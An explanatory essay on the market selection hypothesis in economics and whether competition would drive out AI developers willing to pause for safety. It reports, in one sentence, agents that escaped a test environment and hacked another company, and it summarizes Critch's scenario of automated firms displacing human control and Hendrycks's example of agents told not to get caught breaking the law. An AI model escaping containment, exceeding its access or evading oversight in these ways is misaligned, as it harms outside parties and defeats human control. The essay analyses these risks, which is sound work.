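# The market selection hypothesis and whether markets weed out cautious AI developers

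## What did Alchian and Friedman claim about markets and profit?

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, so the survivors act as if they maximized it. People now often apply it to artificial intelligence, arguing that a company willing to stop work on an AI system for safety reasons would lose out to rivals that continue.

The American economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman wrote the two classic statements of the market selection hypothesis, Alchian in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) and Friedman in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). They made different claims, although later writers cite them together so often that the two can look like one argument. Alchian held that firms that make money outlast firms that lose it, while Friedman held that the firms still in business come close to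 making as much money as they could.

### The quarrel over marginal cost

Economics textbooks explain a firm's output with two quantities. Marginal cost is what one more unit adds to the firm's costs, and marginal revenue is what it adds to the firm's revenue. If the hundredth table costs a furniture maker $80 to make and brings in an extra $95, it adds $15 to profit, but if it brings in only $70, it reduces profit by $10. If R(q) is revenue and C(q) is cost at output q, profit is R(q) − C(q), which peaks where marginal revenue equals marginal cost, or R′(q) = C′(q). Economists call this reasoning marginal analysis and use it to predict how prices, output and hiring respond when a tax or a wage changes.

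*One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) recounts how Robert Hall and Charles Hitch challenged marginal analysis in 1939. They found that firms set prices by a rule of thumb, starting from the full cost of production. In 1946 Richard Lester extended the challenge to wages. Marginal analysis implies that a firm hires until one more worker adds no more to revenue than the worker costs, so higher wages mean fewer jobs. Lester's side had questionnaires from managers and findings that hiring barely responded to wages.

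Fritz Machlup answered Lester in the same journal by comparing business decisions to driving. A full theory of overtaking has the driver estimate the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, then calculate the acceleration needed. Real drivers judge by eye, but the theory can still be useful for predicting traffic. Two decades later, in *Theories of the Firm*, Machlup (1967) called the dispute a draw, since marginal analysis still dominated the textbooks while journal articles kept appearing on possible replacements. He also admitted a limit to his comparison. The theory can predict that fog will slow traffic in general if there are many cars on the road, but with very few cars, someone has to study the individual drivers.

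Lester argued that the theory must be wrong because businessmen do not calculate marginal cost, while Machlup defended it by saying that in effect they do. Alchian, who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought both had missed the point because it hardly matters what managers think they are doing. This idea came to him while he was teaching the two articles to a class. He considered it too obvious to publish until a colleague, Stephen Enke, talked him into writing it up, according to Levallois.

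### Alchian's travellers

Alchian started from an argument by the economist Gerhard Tintner. Under uncertainty, a manager can choose only an action, and each action has a spread of possible profits, only one of which will happen. Suppose one plan has a higher average profit but might end in a large loss, while another has a lower average and little risk. Neither plan can be called the profit-maximizing one, because the two spreads overlap. A manager can prefer one spread to the other, and can say afterwards which action would have earned the most, but can't use "maximize profit" as a rule for choosing beforehand.

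Alchian argued that firms that realize a positive profit stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever mix of reasoning and luck produced the result. Success is relative to a firm's actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if the whole field is loafing. He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profit is to go to the venturesome and lucky rather than the careful and logical.

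Alchian's main illustration assumes no foresight. Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each picking a road at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving after a while, even though no traveller planned a route. An onlooker might call the drivers on that road wise. If the petrol supply then shifted to a different road, some stranded travellers would start moving again, and the pattern of traffic would change without any driver having changed course.

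On this view, a company's long survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins. Each pair tosses once a second, eight hours a day, until both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Judging whether a century-old company survived through skill therefore requires knowing how many companies started out.

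The same reasoning answers the objection from Lester's questionnaires. Suppose that wages rise and every businessman truthfully reports that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour per machine now have lower costs than the others, so they are less likely to go bankrupt, and the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls. An economist who had used marginal analysis to predict that fall would be right, even though no firm changed its own ratio.

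Alchian believed that managers act with purpose rather than at random, and the later part of his paper takes this into account. He thought they mostly copy whatever successful firms visibly have in common, such as a customary markup or the usual accounting ratios, so it is unsurprising that Hall and Hitch found firms using rules of thumb. Some managers copy badly and happen on something better. Managers also use trial and error, but he doubted that this would lead them to the best available policy. He compared them to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of the rock it is on but may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. When conditions keep changing, a manager also cannot compare the result of this year's experiment with what another choice would have brought.

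### From positive profit to maximum profit

In a 1951 passage quoted in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Enke argued that where firms actively compete, rather than operate as isolated monopolies, the only ones to survive in the long run will be those that have optimized "almost or completely", by luck or by skill. He concluded that economists can then make predictions about the industry as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profit.

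An invented example shows how competition could close the gap between Alchian's standard and the textbook's. Three firms make the same product at $8, $9 and $10 a unit, including the return their owners need to stay in the business. At a price of $12, all three make a profit and survive. The cheaper producers then expand, supply grows, and the price drops to $8.50. Now only the firm with the lowest costs makes a profit. But if an untried method would cut the cost to $6, the $8 firm survives while making much less profit than it could.

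Friedman argued that economists should judge any theory, not only the theory of the firm, by the accuracy of its predictions, and that it is a mistake to reject one because its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, one can predict fairly well where the leaves on a tree will be dense by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, given its neighbours, and knows the physics needed to find it. Leaves don't know physics, but they grow better where there is more sun, so the result is the same. Similarly, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player solves the equations of motion. No player does, but someone whose shots were not roughly as good as the equations would produce would not be an expert.

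Friedman then argues that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they were seeking to maximize their expected returns and had all the cost and demand figures they needed. He preferred "expected returns" to "profit" because he accepted Alchian's point that nobody can deliberately maximize profit in advance. Managers may act out of habit or by pure chance, but a business prospers and gains resources with which to expand if its behaviour matches what a rational, informed maximizer would choose, and tends to lose resources if it doesn't. Friedman concludes that this "natural selection" helps to validate the hypothesis that firms maximize returns.

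Friedman's conclusion is much stronger than Alchian's. Alchian described the pursuit of positive profit as the condition of survival, and he said that equating it with maximum profit under perfect competition hides an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption". He warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in expecting firms to converge on what perfect foresight would have recommended. Selection works only on actions that somebody has tried. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue on the subject, treats Friedman's argument as the extreme form and Alchian's as much milder. Popular accounts tend to miss this difference. Econlib, an online economics library, credits Alchian with the view that surviving companies are the ones whose managers "came close to maximizing profits", which is Friedman's position, or Enke's.

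Friedman relied less on selection than on the long record of economists applying the maximizing hypothesis to particular problems without its predictions failing, though he conceded that this record is very hard to document. A reader who doubts the record is left with the selection argument, which requires a mechanism.

### How a firm could lose its place

Friedman allowed that a losing firm can last if someone outside supplies it with resources. Blume and Easley (2002) therefore separate two versions of the hypothesis in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*.

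One mechanism is retained earnings, the profit that a firm keeps and reinvests instead of paying out to its owners. Suppose two firms of equal size reinvest everything, and one earns 10% a year on its capital while the other earns 5%. After fifty years the first is about ten times as large as the second. If this goes on, the slower firm's share of the market shrinks towards zero, even though it has never made a loss. Economists have since proved results of this kind, but the results depend heavily on the conditions assumed.

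In the other version, selection works through the capital market, where firms raise money from outside investors. There, a firm that does not maximize profit cannot persuade anyone to fund it. This could work much faster than compounding, since a firm with no funds closes at once. But investors who misjudge a firm's prospects, or want something from it besides profit, can keep it going for years, even if it would have failed on retained earnings alone.

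In this literature, a firm "survives" if it avoids bankruptcy or, in a stronger sense, if its market share does not shrink toward zero. The slower firm in the compounding example survives only in the first sense. Alchian used both ideas, writing at one point of firms that disappear and at another of firms that grow relative to others until they become the prevailing type.

The biological language makes it easy to confuse selection with adaptation. In selection, an industry changes because some firms grow and others shrink or close, while each firm's behaviour stays fixed. In adaptation, the industry changes because firms alter their own behaviour, under pressure or by imitation. After a rise in wages, the average firm may use less labour because the labour-heavy firms closed or because they bought machines, and economists cannot tell which happened from industry averages alone. Friedman's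 examples blur the distinction a little, since his leaves are mostly a case of selection, while a billiard player gets good by practising. Alchian was more careful. He pointed out that survivors may look as if they had adapted to their environment when the environment had "adopted" them, and he warned economists against their own version of Lysenkoism, after the Soviet agronomist who taught that organisms pass on traits acquired during life. If fewer AI companies are cautious in ten years' time, the cautious ones may have lost their market, or they may have kept it and stopped being cautious.

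### Penrose, Koopmans and Winter

Edith Penrose, who later became known for her own theory of how firms grow, published the first major criticism in 1952. As Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, Penrose argued that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common. She thought that firms and organisms do not, because people run firms deliberately. Striving for profit is a large part of what any theory of the firm has to explain, and a biological analogy leaves it out. She also worried that talk of natural selection gives the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'", and even of inevitability, and draws attention away from human decisions and public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had likened the growth of a large business to breeding a fine rose by sacrificing the early buds around it.

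Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on biology, and that he had added the comparison because readers of an early draft urged him to include it to help explain the theory. The reply is sound. His story of the roads out of Chicago involves no biology, and he had never denied that managers have purposes, only that an economist needs to know them to predict which firms will last. But the reply does not address Penrose's political worry about how people use the argument.

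Her rejoinder, also from 1953, raised a more basic objection. Survival gives the same results as profit maximization only if competition is intense, and Gojon (2023), in a paper for a student conference, reports that she called this requirement a *deus ex machina*. Competition is ordinarily intense because people look for profit, enter the trades where they see it and undercut the firms already there. If firms act at random instead, that pressure seems to disappear. A defender can answer that growth out of retained earnings supplies some pressure by itself, as in the example of the three firms, where the cheaper producers expanded and the price fell. Even so, her objection means that the strength of competition has to be measured industry by industry. A firm that earns large rents, meaning profit above what it needs to stay in business, can give up a good deal of profit and still cover its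 costs.

Tjalling Koopmans raised a different difficulty in 1957. He argued that if economists believe in profit maximization because firms that depart from it suffer, they should "postulate that basis itself" and build their theory on selection rather than on the maximizing behaviour it produces only in certain circumstances. Friedman's essay suggests a reply, which is that assuming profit maximization is an acceptable shortcut as long as it predicts well, just as nobody needs a model of air resistance to time a ball dropped from a roof. That reply would be enough if selection reliably led to the outcome the shortcut predicts. But as some firms grow and others shrink, output and prices change, and the most profitable policy may change too. Blume and Easley later showed that such an industry need not settle down, even when the only firms left in it are profit maximizers.

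*Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964) was the first attempt to work out what selection requires. One requirement is stable behaviour, because selection can favour a policy only if firms keep it as they grow. Friedman allowed for behaviour based on habit or random chance, but random chance does not meet this requirement, while habit would. Suppose a firm hits on the profit-maximizing price this year by luck, earns well and expands. If it draws its price at random again next year, the extra resources belong to a firm that is no longer following the policy that earned them.

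Selection can also favour profit-maximizing firms only if some exist, as Blume and Easley observe. A defender can fairly answer both objections. Firms do have lasting routines, including the customary markups that started the dispute, and new entrants and imperfect imitators keep introducing new ones. But these answers are in tension. When firms change their behaviour more readily, selection has a wider range of behaviour to act on, but there is less reason to expect last year's winner to behave the same way this year.

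Market selection can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* cites 1994 simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competing organizations took very long to approach a steady state, and weaker strategies often survived permanently if they became established early. Defenders of the hypothesis have always said that its results appear in the long run. Researchers can look for those results in many decades of history for bakeries or steel mills, but an industry that is only a few years old has not had time to produce that evidence.

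## How does the argument run when it is applied to AI developers?

Frontier AI is a young industry of this kind. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. There is little history to show which of them last, so people who apply the market selection hypothesis to them argue mostly from theory or from what they see at work.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

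On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few smaller companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the world may need a way to buy time if progress outruns people's ability to understand or control the results. But they said that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole field.

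The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*) put the number of signatories at 1,224 a day later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta...*) that they don't want a pause now but want the option of one later.

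The signatories are well placed to notice competitive pressure, but they are a self-selected minority. Mowshowitz quotes a count in which they make up about 4% of the staff that LinkedIn lists for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google combined, with 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google. They did not estimate how much a company would lose if it alone slowed down.

"Pressure" could mean several things, and the signatories describe it differently. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the 70 public comments posted by akrolsmir (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI comes close to a selection argument when he writes that competitive pressure rewards whichever company or country will move fastest and accept the most risk. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that nobody is willing to stop alone, which is a claim about what companies choose rather than about which companies last. Two other comments describe adaptation rather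 than selection. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic described pressure on the labs to cut corners on safety, and Jon Wolverton of Google thought competition was forcing all of them to minimize their work on catastrophic risks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a game in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Suppose two developers score 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. A developer that wants the highest score will race, and researchers have built race models on this structure. But a developer that slows down anyway scores 0 and remains in the game for the next round. The dilemma therefore explains why developers that care mostly about winning don't slow down, while the selection argument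 is about developers that would slow down regardless of the score. That argument needs the further claim that a low score today leaves a developer with fewer resources tomorrow.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* quotes a blunt reply to the signatories from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Sinofsky is right that they could. Amodei runs one of the companies and can order a halt. But the signatories wrote of pressure, and a company can be under pressure not to stop even when it is able to. The selection argument is about what happens to a developer after it stops. Still, Sinofsky's reply fairly puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a company has to keep going, since that excuse is convenient for a company that wants to. The Next Web also reports the suspicion that large labs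 back safety rules to keep smaller rivals out, but notes that nobody has proved this motive.

Some people make a similar argument about countries. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That may be a good reason for a government to keep going, but it isn't market selection, because countries don't go out of business when they earn less than their rivals. Chinese companies matter to the selection argument only to the extent that they would take customers or investors from an American developer that paused.

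### Alexander, Critch and Hendrycks

In the 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses Moloch, a monstrous god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, as a name for any system that all its members hate and none of them can leave. In one example, rats settle an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, the rats that give up art to look for food leave more offspring, and after enough generations there are no artists left. In another, a clothing manufacturer would like to pay its workers more, but it would have to raise its prices, and cheaper rivals would bankrupt it. Alexander concludes that when people compete hard enough over one thing, they sacrifice everything else they could trade for it and end up no better placed against each other than when they began.

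The rats are a case of pure selection, because no rat changes its habits. The clothing manufacturer can either cut wages or go bankrupt, so that example covers adaptation as well. Both examples depend on very strong competition. The manufacturer makes almost no profit, so it can't afford higher wages. Alexander accepts this condition and gives other examples, such as universities and scientific journals, where competition is too weak to drive anyone out. So before applying the essay to AI, one has to know whether frontier developers face competition as strong as the manufacturer's or as weak as a university's, which is the same objection Penrose made to Alchian.

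In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) applies similar reasoning to AI. He describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. For example, when a group is walking to a restaurant and one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Critch's main story is about software that can do a manager's job. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with each other, until they no longer need people and gradually use up resources that people need to live. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers, with the same result. Critch compares competitive pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat, that corrects any departure from the path.

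On this view, persuading a single company to be careful achieves little. Critch gives the example of races between AI companies, saying that a company that tries to keep its safety standards falls behind. This is close to the claim about pausing, but Critch takes it from earlier work on AI races and does not test it. Critch also cites later research that found races to the top as well as to the bottom, and that predicted competition would work differently in different industries. The stories show how the process could unfold if slower companies do fall behind, but they don't establish how far behind they would fall or how soon.

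*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, by the director of the Center for AI Safety (Hendrycks 2023), makes the fullest use of evolutionary theory. It takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because companies will adapt AI agents to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and copy whatever works best. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first will not do, so Hendrycks expects more companies to adopt agents like it.

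Hendrycks mainly describes selection among AI systems, where companies do the selecting and no company has to fail. One of the paper's examples is the web browser. Microsoft stopped developing Internet Explorer in 2022, after it lost its users to Google's Chrome, but the company survived and moved to a new browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has been eroding safety throughout the history of AI. People could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas today's systems learn for themselves in ways that even their makers do not fully understand. The newer methods replaced the older ones because they performed better. This shift is good evidence that developers will give up some safety for performance, and that those who care about safety face rivals tempted to take shortcuts. It is weaker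 evidence that cautious developers go out of business, because a developer could switch methods and stay in business.

### Five premises

Applied to pausing, the selection argument concerns a developer's willingness to pause, meaning its disposition to stop training, releasing or running an AI system for safety reasons at a cost to itself. The case that matters most is a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops while its rivals continue. The argument has five premises:

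1. Developers differ in their willingness to pause, and the differences last.
2. Willingness to pause lowers a developer's profit.
3. A developer with lower profit grows more slowly or raises less money from outside.
4. This loss removes the developer, or its influence, before its willingness to pause matters.
5. Nothing offsets the loss.

If all five premises hold, the developers at the frontier when a pause is most needed will be the ones least willing to pause. The conclusion is less certain than any single premise, so it isn't enough for each one to sound plausible. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. This calculation is only an illustration, because the premises are not really independent. For example, a developer whose customers pay extra for restraint might be an exception to both the second and the fifth.

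Researchers would have to follow the same companies through several similar decisions to find out whether the differences last. If they do, a developer that held back one model over a safety worry should be more likely than its rivals to hold back the next, even after a change of chief executive or a large investment. Published promises are poor evidence because they are easy to make. Winter showed that selection can favour a policy only if firms keep it as they grow, and the same is true of selection against one.

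The effect on profit is harder to measure, because nobody can observe the same developer both pausing and not pausing. The best available evidence would come from comparing how sales, prices and staff departures change after a developer delays with how they change at similar developers over the same months. Measuring the effect of profit on growth requires investment records as well as company accounts, because a developer funded by investors can grow for years while making a loss. For such a company, the important question is whether investors give it less money because it might pause.

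The fourth premise is about timing. Suppose two developers start at the same size, and one doubles every year while the more cautious one grows by 80%. The cautious developer accounts for 42% of their combined size after three years and 26% after ten. It remains in business, but whether it still has influence depends on the cost of training a frontier model. If that cost rises as fast as the leader grows, a much smaller developer may become unable to afford frontier training while its business is still healthy.

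The signatories' own expectations count against this premise. Wolfe wrote that many experts think an explosive acceleration of AI research is plausible within two years. If they are right, developers will be more tempted to race, but slower growth will have little time to drive any of them out of the market before the decisions that matter. For the premise to hold on that timetable, a developer would have to lose its place suddenly, for example because investors refused to fund its next model.

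A single large offset would refute the fifth premise. Customers might pay more for a developer's restraint, skilled people might prefer to work there, or a law might impose the same costs on its rivals. High economic rents would also make the loss easier to bear.

### Three meanings of caution

People use "caution" to mean different things, and competition affects each differently. A company can be cautious with money, keeping cash in reserve and avoiding debt. This lowers its returns in good years and makes bankruptcy less likely in bad ones, but it doesn't particularly protect outsiders. A company can also make its product safer for the people who buy it. A bank choosing an AI agent to handle its accounts will pay more for one that doesn't leak customers' details, so competition may well reward that kind of safety.

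The third kind of caution is giving up profit to spare other people harm. If a developer releases a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, much of the damage falls on hospitals that never bought the model. That damage is an external cost, meaning harm that a firm causes to others and that does not lower its own profit. A developer that holds the model back loses the sales, while the benefit goes mostly to strangers. The argument about pausing is mainly about this kind of caution, so evidence that businesses prefer reliable AI, or that companies with large reserves last longer, does not refute it.

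Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, agreed with the objection that competition rewards safety whenever developers need it to win. Dafoe replied that the safety at issue is what remains after subtracting the part that helps a developer compete. If a developer spends $100 million on testing its models and earns back $70 million because customers trust the results, competition discourages the remaining $30 million of spending.

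This makes the second premise true almost by definition for the remaining part, since anything that paid for itself has already been subtracted. The size of that part has to be measured. It may be small for ordinary testing and very large for a long unilateral pause, because customers have little reason to pay for a model they can't use. Some of the danger may also fall on the developer itself, as Dafoe pointed out, and companies in a close contest can rationally accept more risk to themselves to keep up.

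### Willingness to pause and the pause itself

A developer that is willing to pause may go years without doing so. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of finding a reason to stop, and stopping would cost it 40% of that year's profit. Its willingness then costs an average of 2% of a year's profit. But in a typical year it loses nothing, and its accounts look the same as those of a rival that would never stop. Alchian's kind of selection acts on the profit a firm actually makes, so it can't favor the rival until the developer finds a reason to stop.

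Hendrycks's point about options leads to the same result. Let A be the set of actions a ruthless developer might take, B the subset a cautious one would take, and π(a) the profit from action a. The maximum profit in A is at least as high as the maximum in B, but the two are equal whenever the most profitable action is one the cautious developer would also take. The comparison also assumes that an action earns the same profit whoever takes it, which is false if people treat a developer differently because they know what it is willing to do.

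If being willing to pause costs a developer nothing until it pauses, that willingness can't weaken the developer beforehand. This is a problem for the fourth premise, which says that the cautious developer loses its place before its willingness matters. The large cost comes with the pause itself, which might ruin the developer, but only after it had reached the critical moment and stopped.

There are two ways around the difficulty. First, a developer willing to make a long pause will probably make shorter ones along the way, and the losses from these could add up. OpenAI, for example, paused parts of its model development after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company, according to Axios. Second, people may react to the willingness itself. An investor who thinks a developer might shelve its best product could offer less money today, and a customer could avoid building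 on a model that might be withdrawn. These early reactions also depend on the kind of pause people expect. Investors have less to fear from a developer that would stop only if it could verify that its rivals had stopped. But a developer can also lose staff by seeming too reckless. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' report on the labs' appeals for restraint, though one resignation is not evidence of a trend.

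### Fewer cautious developers, or less caution in each

A fall in the industry's average willingness to pause could come from selection or from adaptation. The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for describing how traits evolve, separates the two. Let sᵢ be developer i's share of the market and cᵢ its willingness to pause, on some agreed scale, and let a prime mark the later values. The change in the industry's average is then

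Σ (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)cᵢ + Σ sᵢ′(cᵢ′ − cᵢ)

where the first sum is selection and the second is adaptation. Say that two developers each have half the market and score 10 and 2, for an average of 6. If the cautious one shrinks to a quarter of the market and neither changes its policy, the average falls to 4. If the shares stay the same and the cautious one lowers its score to 6, the average also falls to 4.

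To show selection, researchers would need to find that developers that were more cautious at the start later lost customers, funding or their place at the frontier because of their caution. Adaptation would mean that a company weakened its rules or made exceptions to them while it stayed in business. The comments from Hadfield and Wolverton are evidence of adaptation from people who have watched it from inside, but they don't show that a developer that refused to cut corners would have failed.

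In Critch's account, the process ends in much the same place whether companies change under competitive pressure or are replaced. Automated rivals replace the banks in one version and the banks automate themselves in another, but people lose control of the money in both. The distinction matters a good deal, however, to anyone trying to prevent that outcome. A charter or an independent board that holds a company to its promises could preserve its willingness to pause if cautious developers are giving way under pressure. But if the market removes developers that stay cautious, the same charter would only prevent the company from abandoning its caution to survive.

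## Do the most profitable firms win when firms grow out of their own earnings?

The market could remove cautious developers because they grow more slowly than their rivals. Economists have worked out this process most fully for firms without outside investors, which can expand only by reinvesting what they earn. This case is the most favourable to the market selection hypothesis, because a firm that earns less than its rivals can't make up the difference with outside money.

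### Winter, Nelson and the growth of profitable firms

As Tokumaru explains in *Innovation and Organization*, each firm in Winter's 1964 model sets its price and output by a fixed rule. Firms that make a profit reinvest it and grow, firms that make a loss shrink, and firms that break even stay the same size. The industry stops changing when all the remaining firms break even, but some of those firms may follow rules that do not always maximize profit. A furniture maker that always produces 500 tables a month does as well as a maximizer for as long as 500 happens to be the best number. The maximizer gains on it only if conditions change for long enough to make the inflexible firm shrink. An AI developer that would pause for safety, but has not yet had a reason to, is in the same position as the furniture maker. Winter also pointed out that a less profitable type of firm can remain common if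 enough new firms of that type keep entering.

Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, compared the textbook analysis of a competitive industry with a selection model of the same industry and proved a theorem connecting the two. Satisficing firms keep a rule until its results are no longer good enough, then look for a new one. Richard Nelson and Winter extended the approach in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which relies heavily on simulations. Blume and Easley's 2007 survey describes one of the book's models, in which prices are constant and every firm can use the same technology, so the same way of running a firm is the most profitable in every period. Firms that adopt it have the most to reinvest, so they grow fastest and eventually dominate the industry, which then looks as if every firm maximized profit.

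A similar result can hold even if firms never grow. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, models an industry that one new firm enters each period, whether or not there is any profit to make. The firm picks an output at random, sticks to it, and closes if its losses ever add up to more than its profits. In the long run, the only surviving firms are those that happened to pick the profit-maximizing output and also have the best technology and the most favourable demand. New entrants keep pushing prices down until no other firm can cover its costs. This partly answers Penrose, who thought that competition would weaken if firms did not seek profit, because in Luo's model random entry is enough to sustain it. But Luo's proof requires each firm to be tiny compared with the market and entry to be cheap, and neither is true of frontier AI.

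Nelson and Winter did not think that such results vindicated Friedman. In *Competition and Selection*, Winter (2008) treats the claim that a firm must maximize profit to survive as an informal summary of a class of theorems, and argues that explicit models expose the strong assumptions behind it. In *Issues and Suggestions for the Study of Industrial Organization*, Nelson (1972) wrote that survival arguments seem to make sense in a world without real change, where firms do familiar things in familiar ways. Where technology changes quickly, it is a mistake to assume that a firm can use any technology its rivals use. The industrialist Henry Kaiser, for example, tried to master the car business and failed. A firm's everyday rules may also be too unstable to build a theory on, though Nelson hoped that the broader strategies behind them would last longer. If willingness to pause is a lasting trait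 of some AI companies, it is probably one of those broader strategies.

### A theorem about who survives

Blume and Easley kept the idea of growth through reinvestment but let prices change. In their 2002 model, workers supply inputs, such as labour, and spend their income as they receive it. Each capitalist owns one firm, which buys and pays for inputs in one period and sells the output in the next. There are no loans or outside investors. The owner spends part of the revenue and leaves the rest in the firm, which has its own rule for using it. Some firms earn as much as they can from the money they have, while others follow worse rules. The technology has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs can produce twice the output, and everyone foresees prices correctly.

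The theorem depends on two numbers for each firm. The discount factor, β, measures the owner's patience. An owner with a β of 0.9 gives next year's satisfaction 90% of the weight of this year's. The return, R, is the revenue next period from one more dollar invested now, so with an R of 1.30 that dollar brings in $1.30.

To compare firm k with firm h, let mₜ be βₖRₖ divided by βₕRₕ in period t. Then look at the running product

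m₁ × m₂ × m₃ × … × mₜ

If this product shrinks towards zero over time, so do firm k's share of the economy's capital and its owner's spending. For example, if m is 0.98 in every period, the product falls to 0.82 after ten periods and 0.13 after a hundred, and firm k disappears in the limit. If m is 0.98 once and 1 in every later period, the product stays at 0.98, and the theorem doesn't imply that firm k disappears.

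The proof starts from how an owner decides what to save. An owner who leaves one more dollar in the firm gives up some satisfaction now and gets R dollars next period. Ignoring changes in consumer prices, an owner who saves the right amount finds the two equally attractive when u′(cₜ) = βRu′(cₜ₊₁), where c is the owner's spending, u′(c) is the satisfaction from an extra dollar of it, and β is the owner's patience. A higher βR makes waiting more worthwhile, so spending grows faster. If owner h's βR exceeds owner k's by a lasting margin, the value of an extra dollar to k grows without limit relative to its value to h. But the economy can produce only so much, which limits h's spending and keeps the value of an extra dollar to h from falling to zero. The value of an extra dollar to k must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if k has almost nothing left to spend. Spending early was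 still k's best plan, given k's patience and the returns on offer.

The result closest to Friedman's claim concerns two firms whose owners are equally patient. One firm maximizes profit, and the other never earns more on the same amount of money. If the second firm falls short by at least some fixed proportion infinitely often, its share of capital shrinks to zero, even if it never makes a loss. The two firms don't have to be in the same industry.

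One exception could matter for AI. If two firms each make something people want that no one else makes, neither disappears, however bad its decisions are. As a firm's output falls, the price of its product rises, which restores its return. A developer whose model can do something no rival's model can would have some protection for as long as that difference lasted.

### Patience can make up for lower profit

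The theorem depends on β times R, not on R alone. For example, suppose that returns are fixed and owners have logarithmic utility, which means that each 1% increase in spending gives them the same extra satisfaction. Blume and Easley use logarithmic utility because it gives the owner a simple best plan, which is to reinvest a share of revenue equal to β.

Firm A takes in $1.30 in revenue for each dollar of capital, and its owner reinvests 90% of that revenue, so its capital grows by a factor of 0.90 × 1.30 = 1.17 each period. Firm B takes in $1.25 per dollar, but its owner reinvests 96%, so its capital grows by a factor of 0.96 × 1.25 = 1.20. If the two firms start out equal, firm B is (1.20/1.17)¹⁰ ≈ 1.29 times as large as firm A after ten periods and more than twelve times as large after a hundred.

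Firm A is more profitable than firm B in every period, and it might be the only one that maximizes profit, yet its market share shrinks towards zero. Its owner may be quite happy with this. Owner A spends 10% of revenue and owner B only 4%, so owner A spends more than owner B for the first 37 periods.

As Blume and Easley recognize, a patient owner can therefore keep an inefficient firm ahead of an efficient one. If both firms maximize profit and their long-run returns are not too far apart, the one with the more patient owner keeps its share. Friedman's conclusion needs the extra assumption that owners who don't maximize profit are no more patient than owners who do. That may often be true, but competition doesn't guarantee it. A family might, for example, run its company less aggressively than it could and also take very little money out.

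The same arithmetic suggests that a cautious developer could make up for a small loss by reinvesting slightly more. Suppose its willingness to pause costs it 2% of its profit every year, while its rivals earn 30% on their capital and reinvest 90% of their revenue. Each dollar of its capital then returns $1.294 instead of $1.30, and it can keep pace by reinvesting 90.4% of its revenue. A developer that already reinvests all its revenue would need outside money to keep pace, and Blume and Easley found selection less reliable once outsiders can invest.

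### When growth changes prices

Nelson and Winter saw that the ranking of decision rules by profit might change with market conditions, but they did not work out how this would affect a whole economy. Blume and Easley later worked this out in two examples in which all owners are equally patient.

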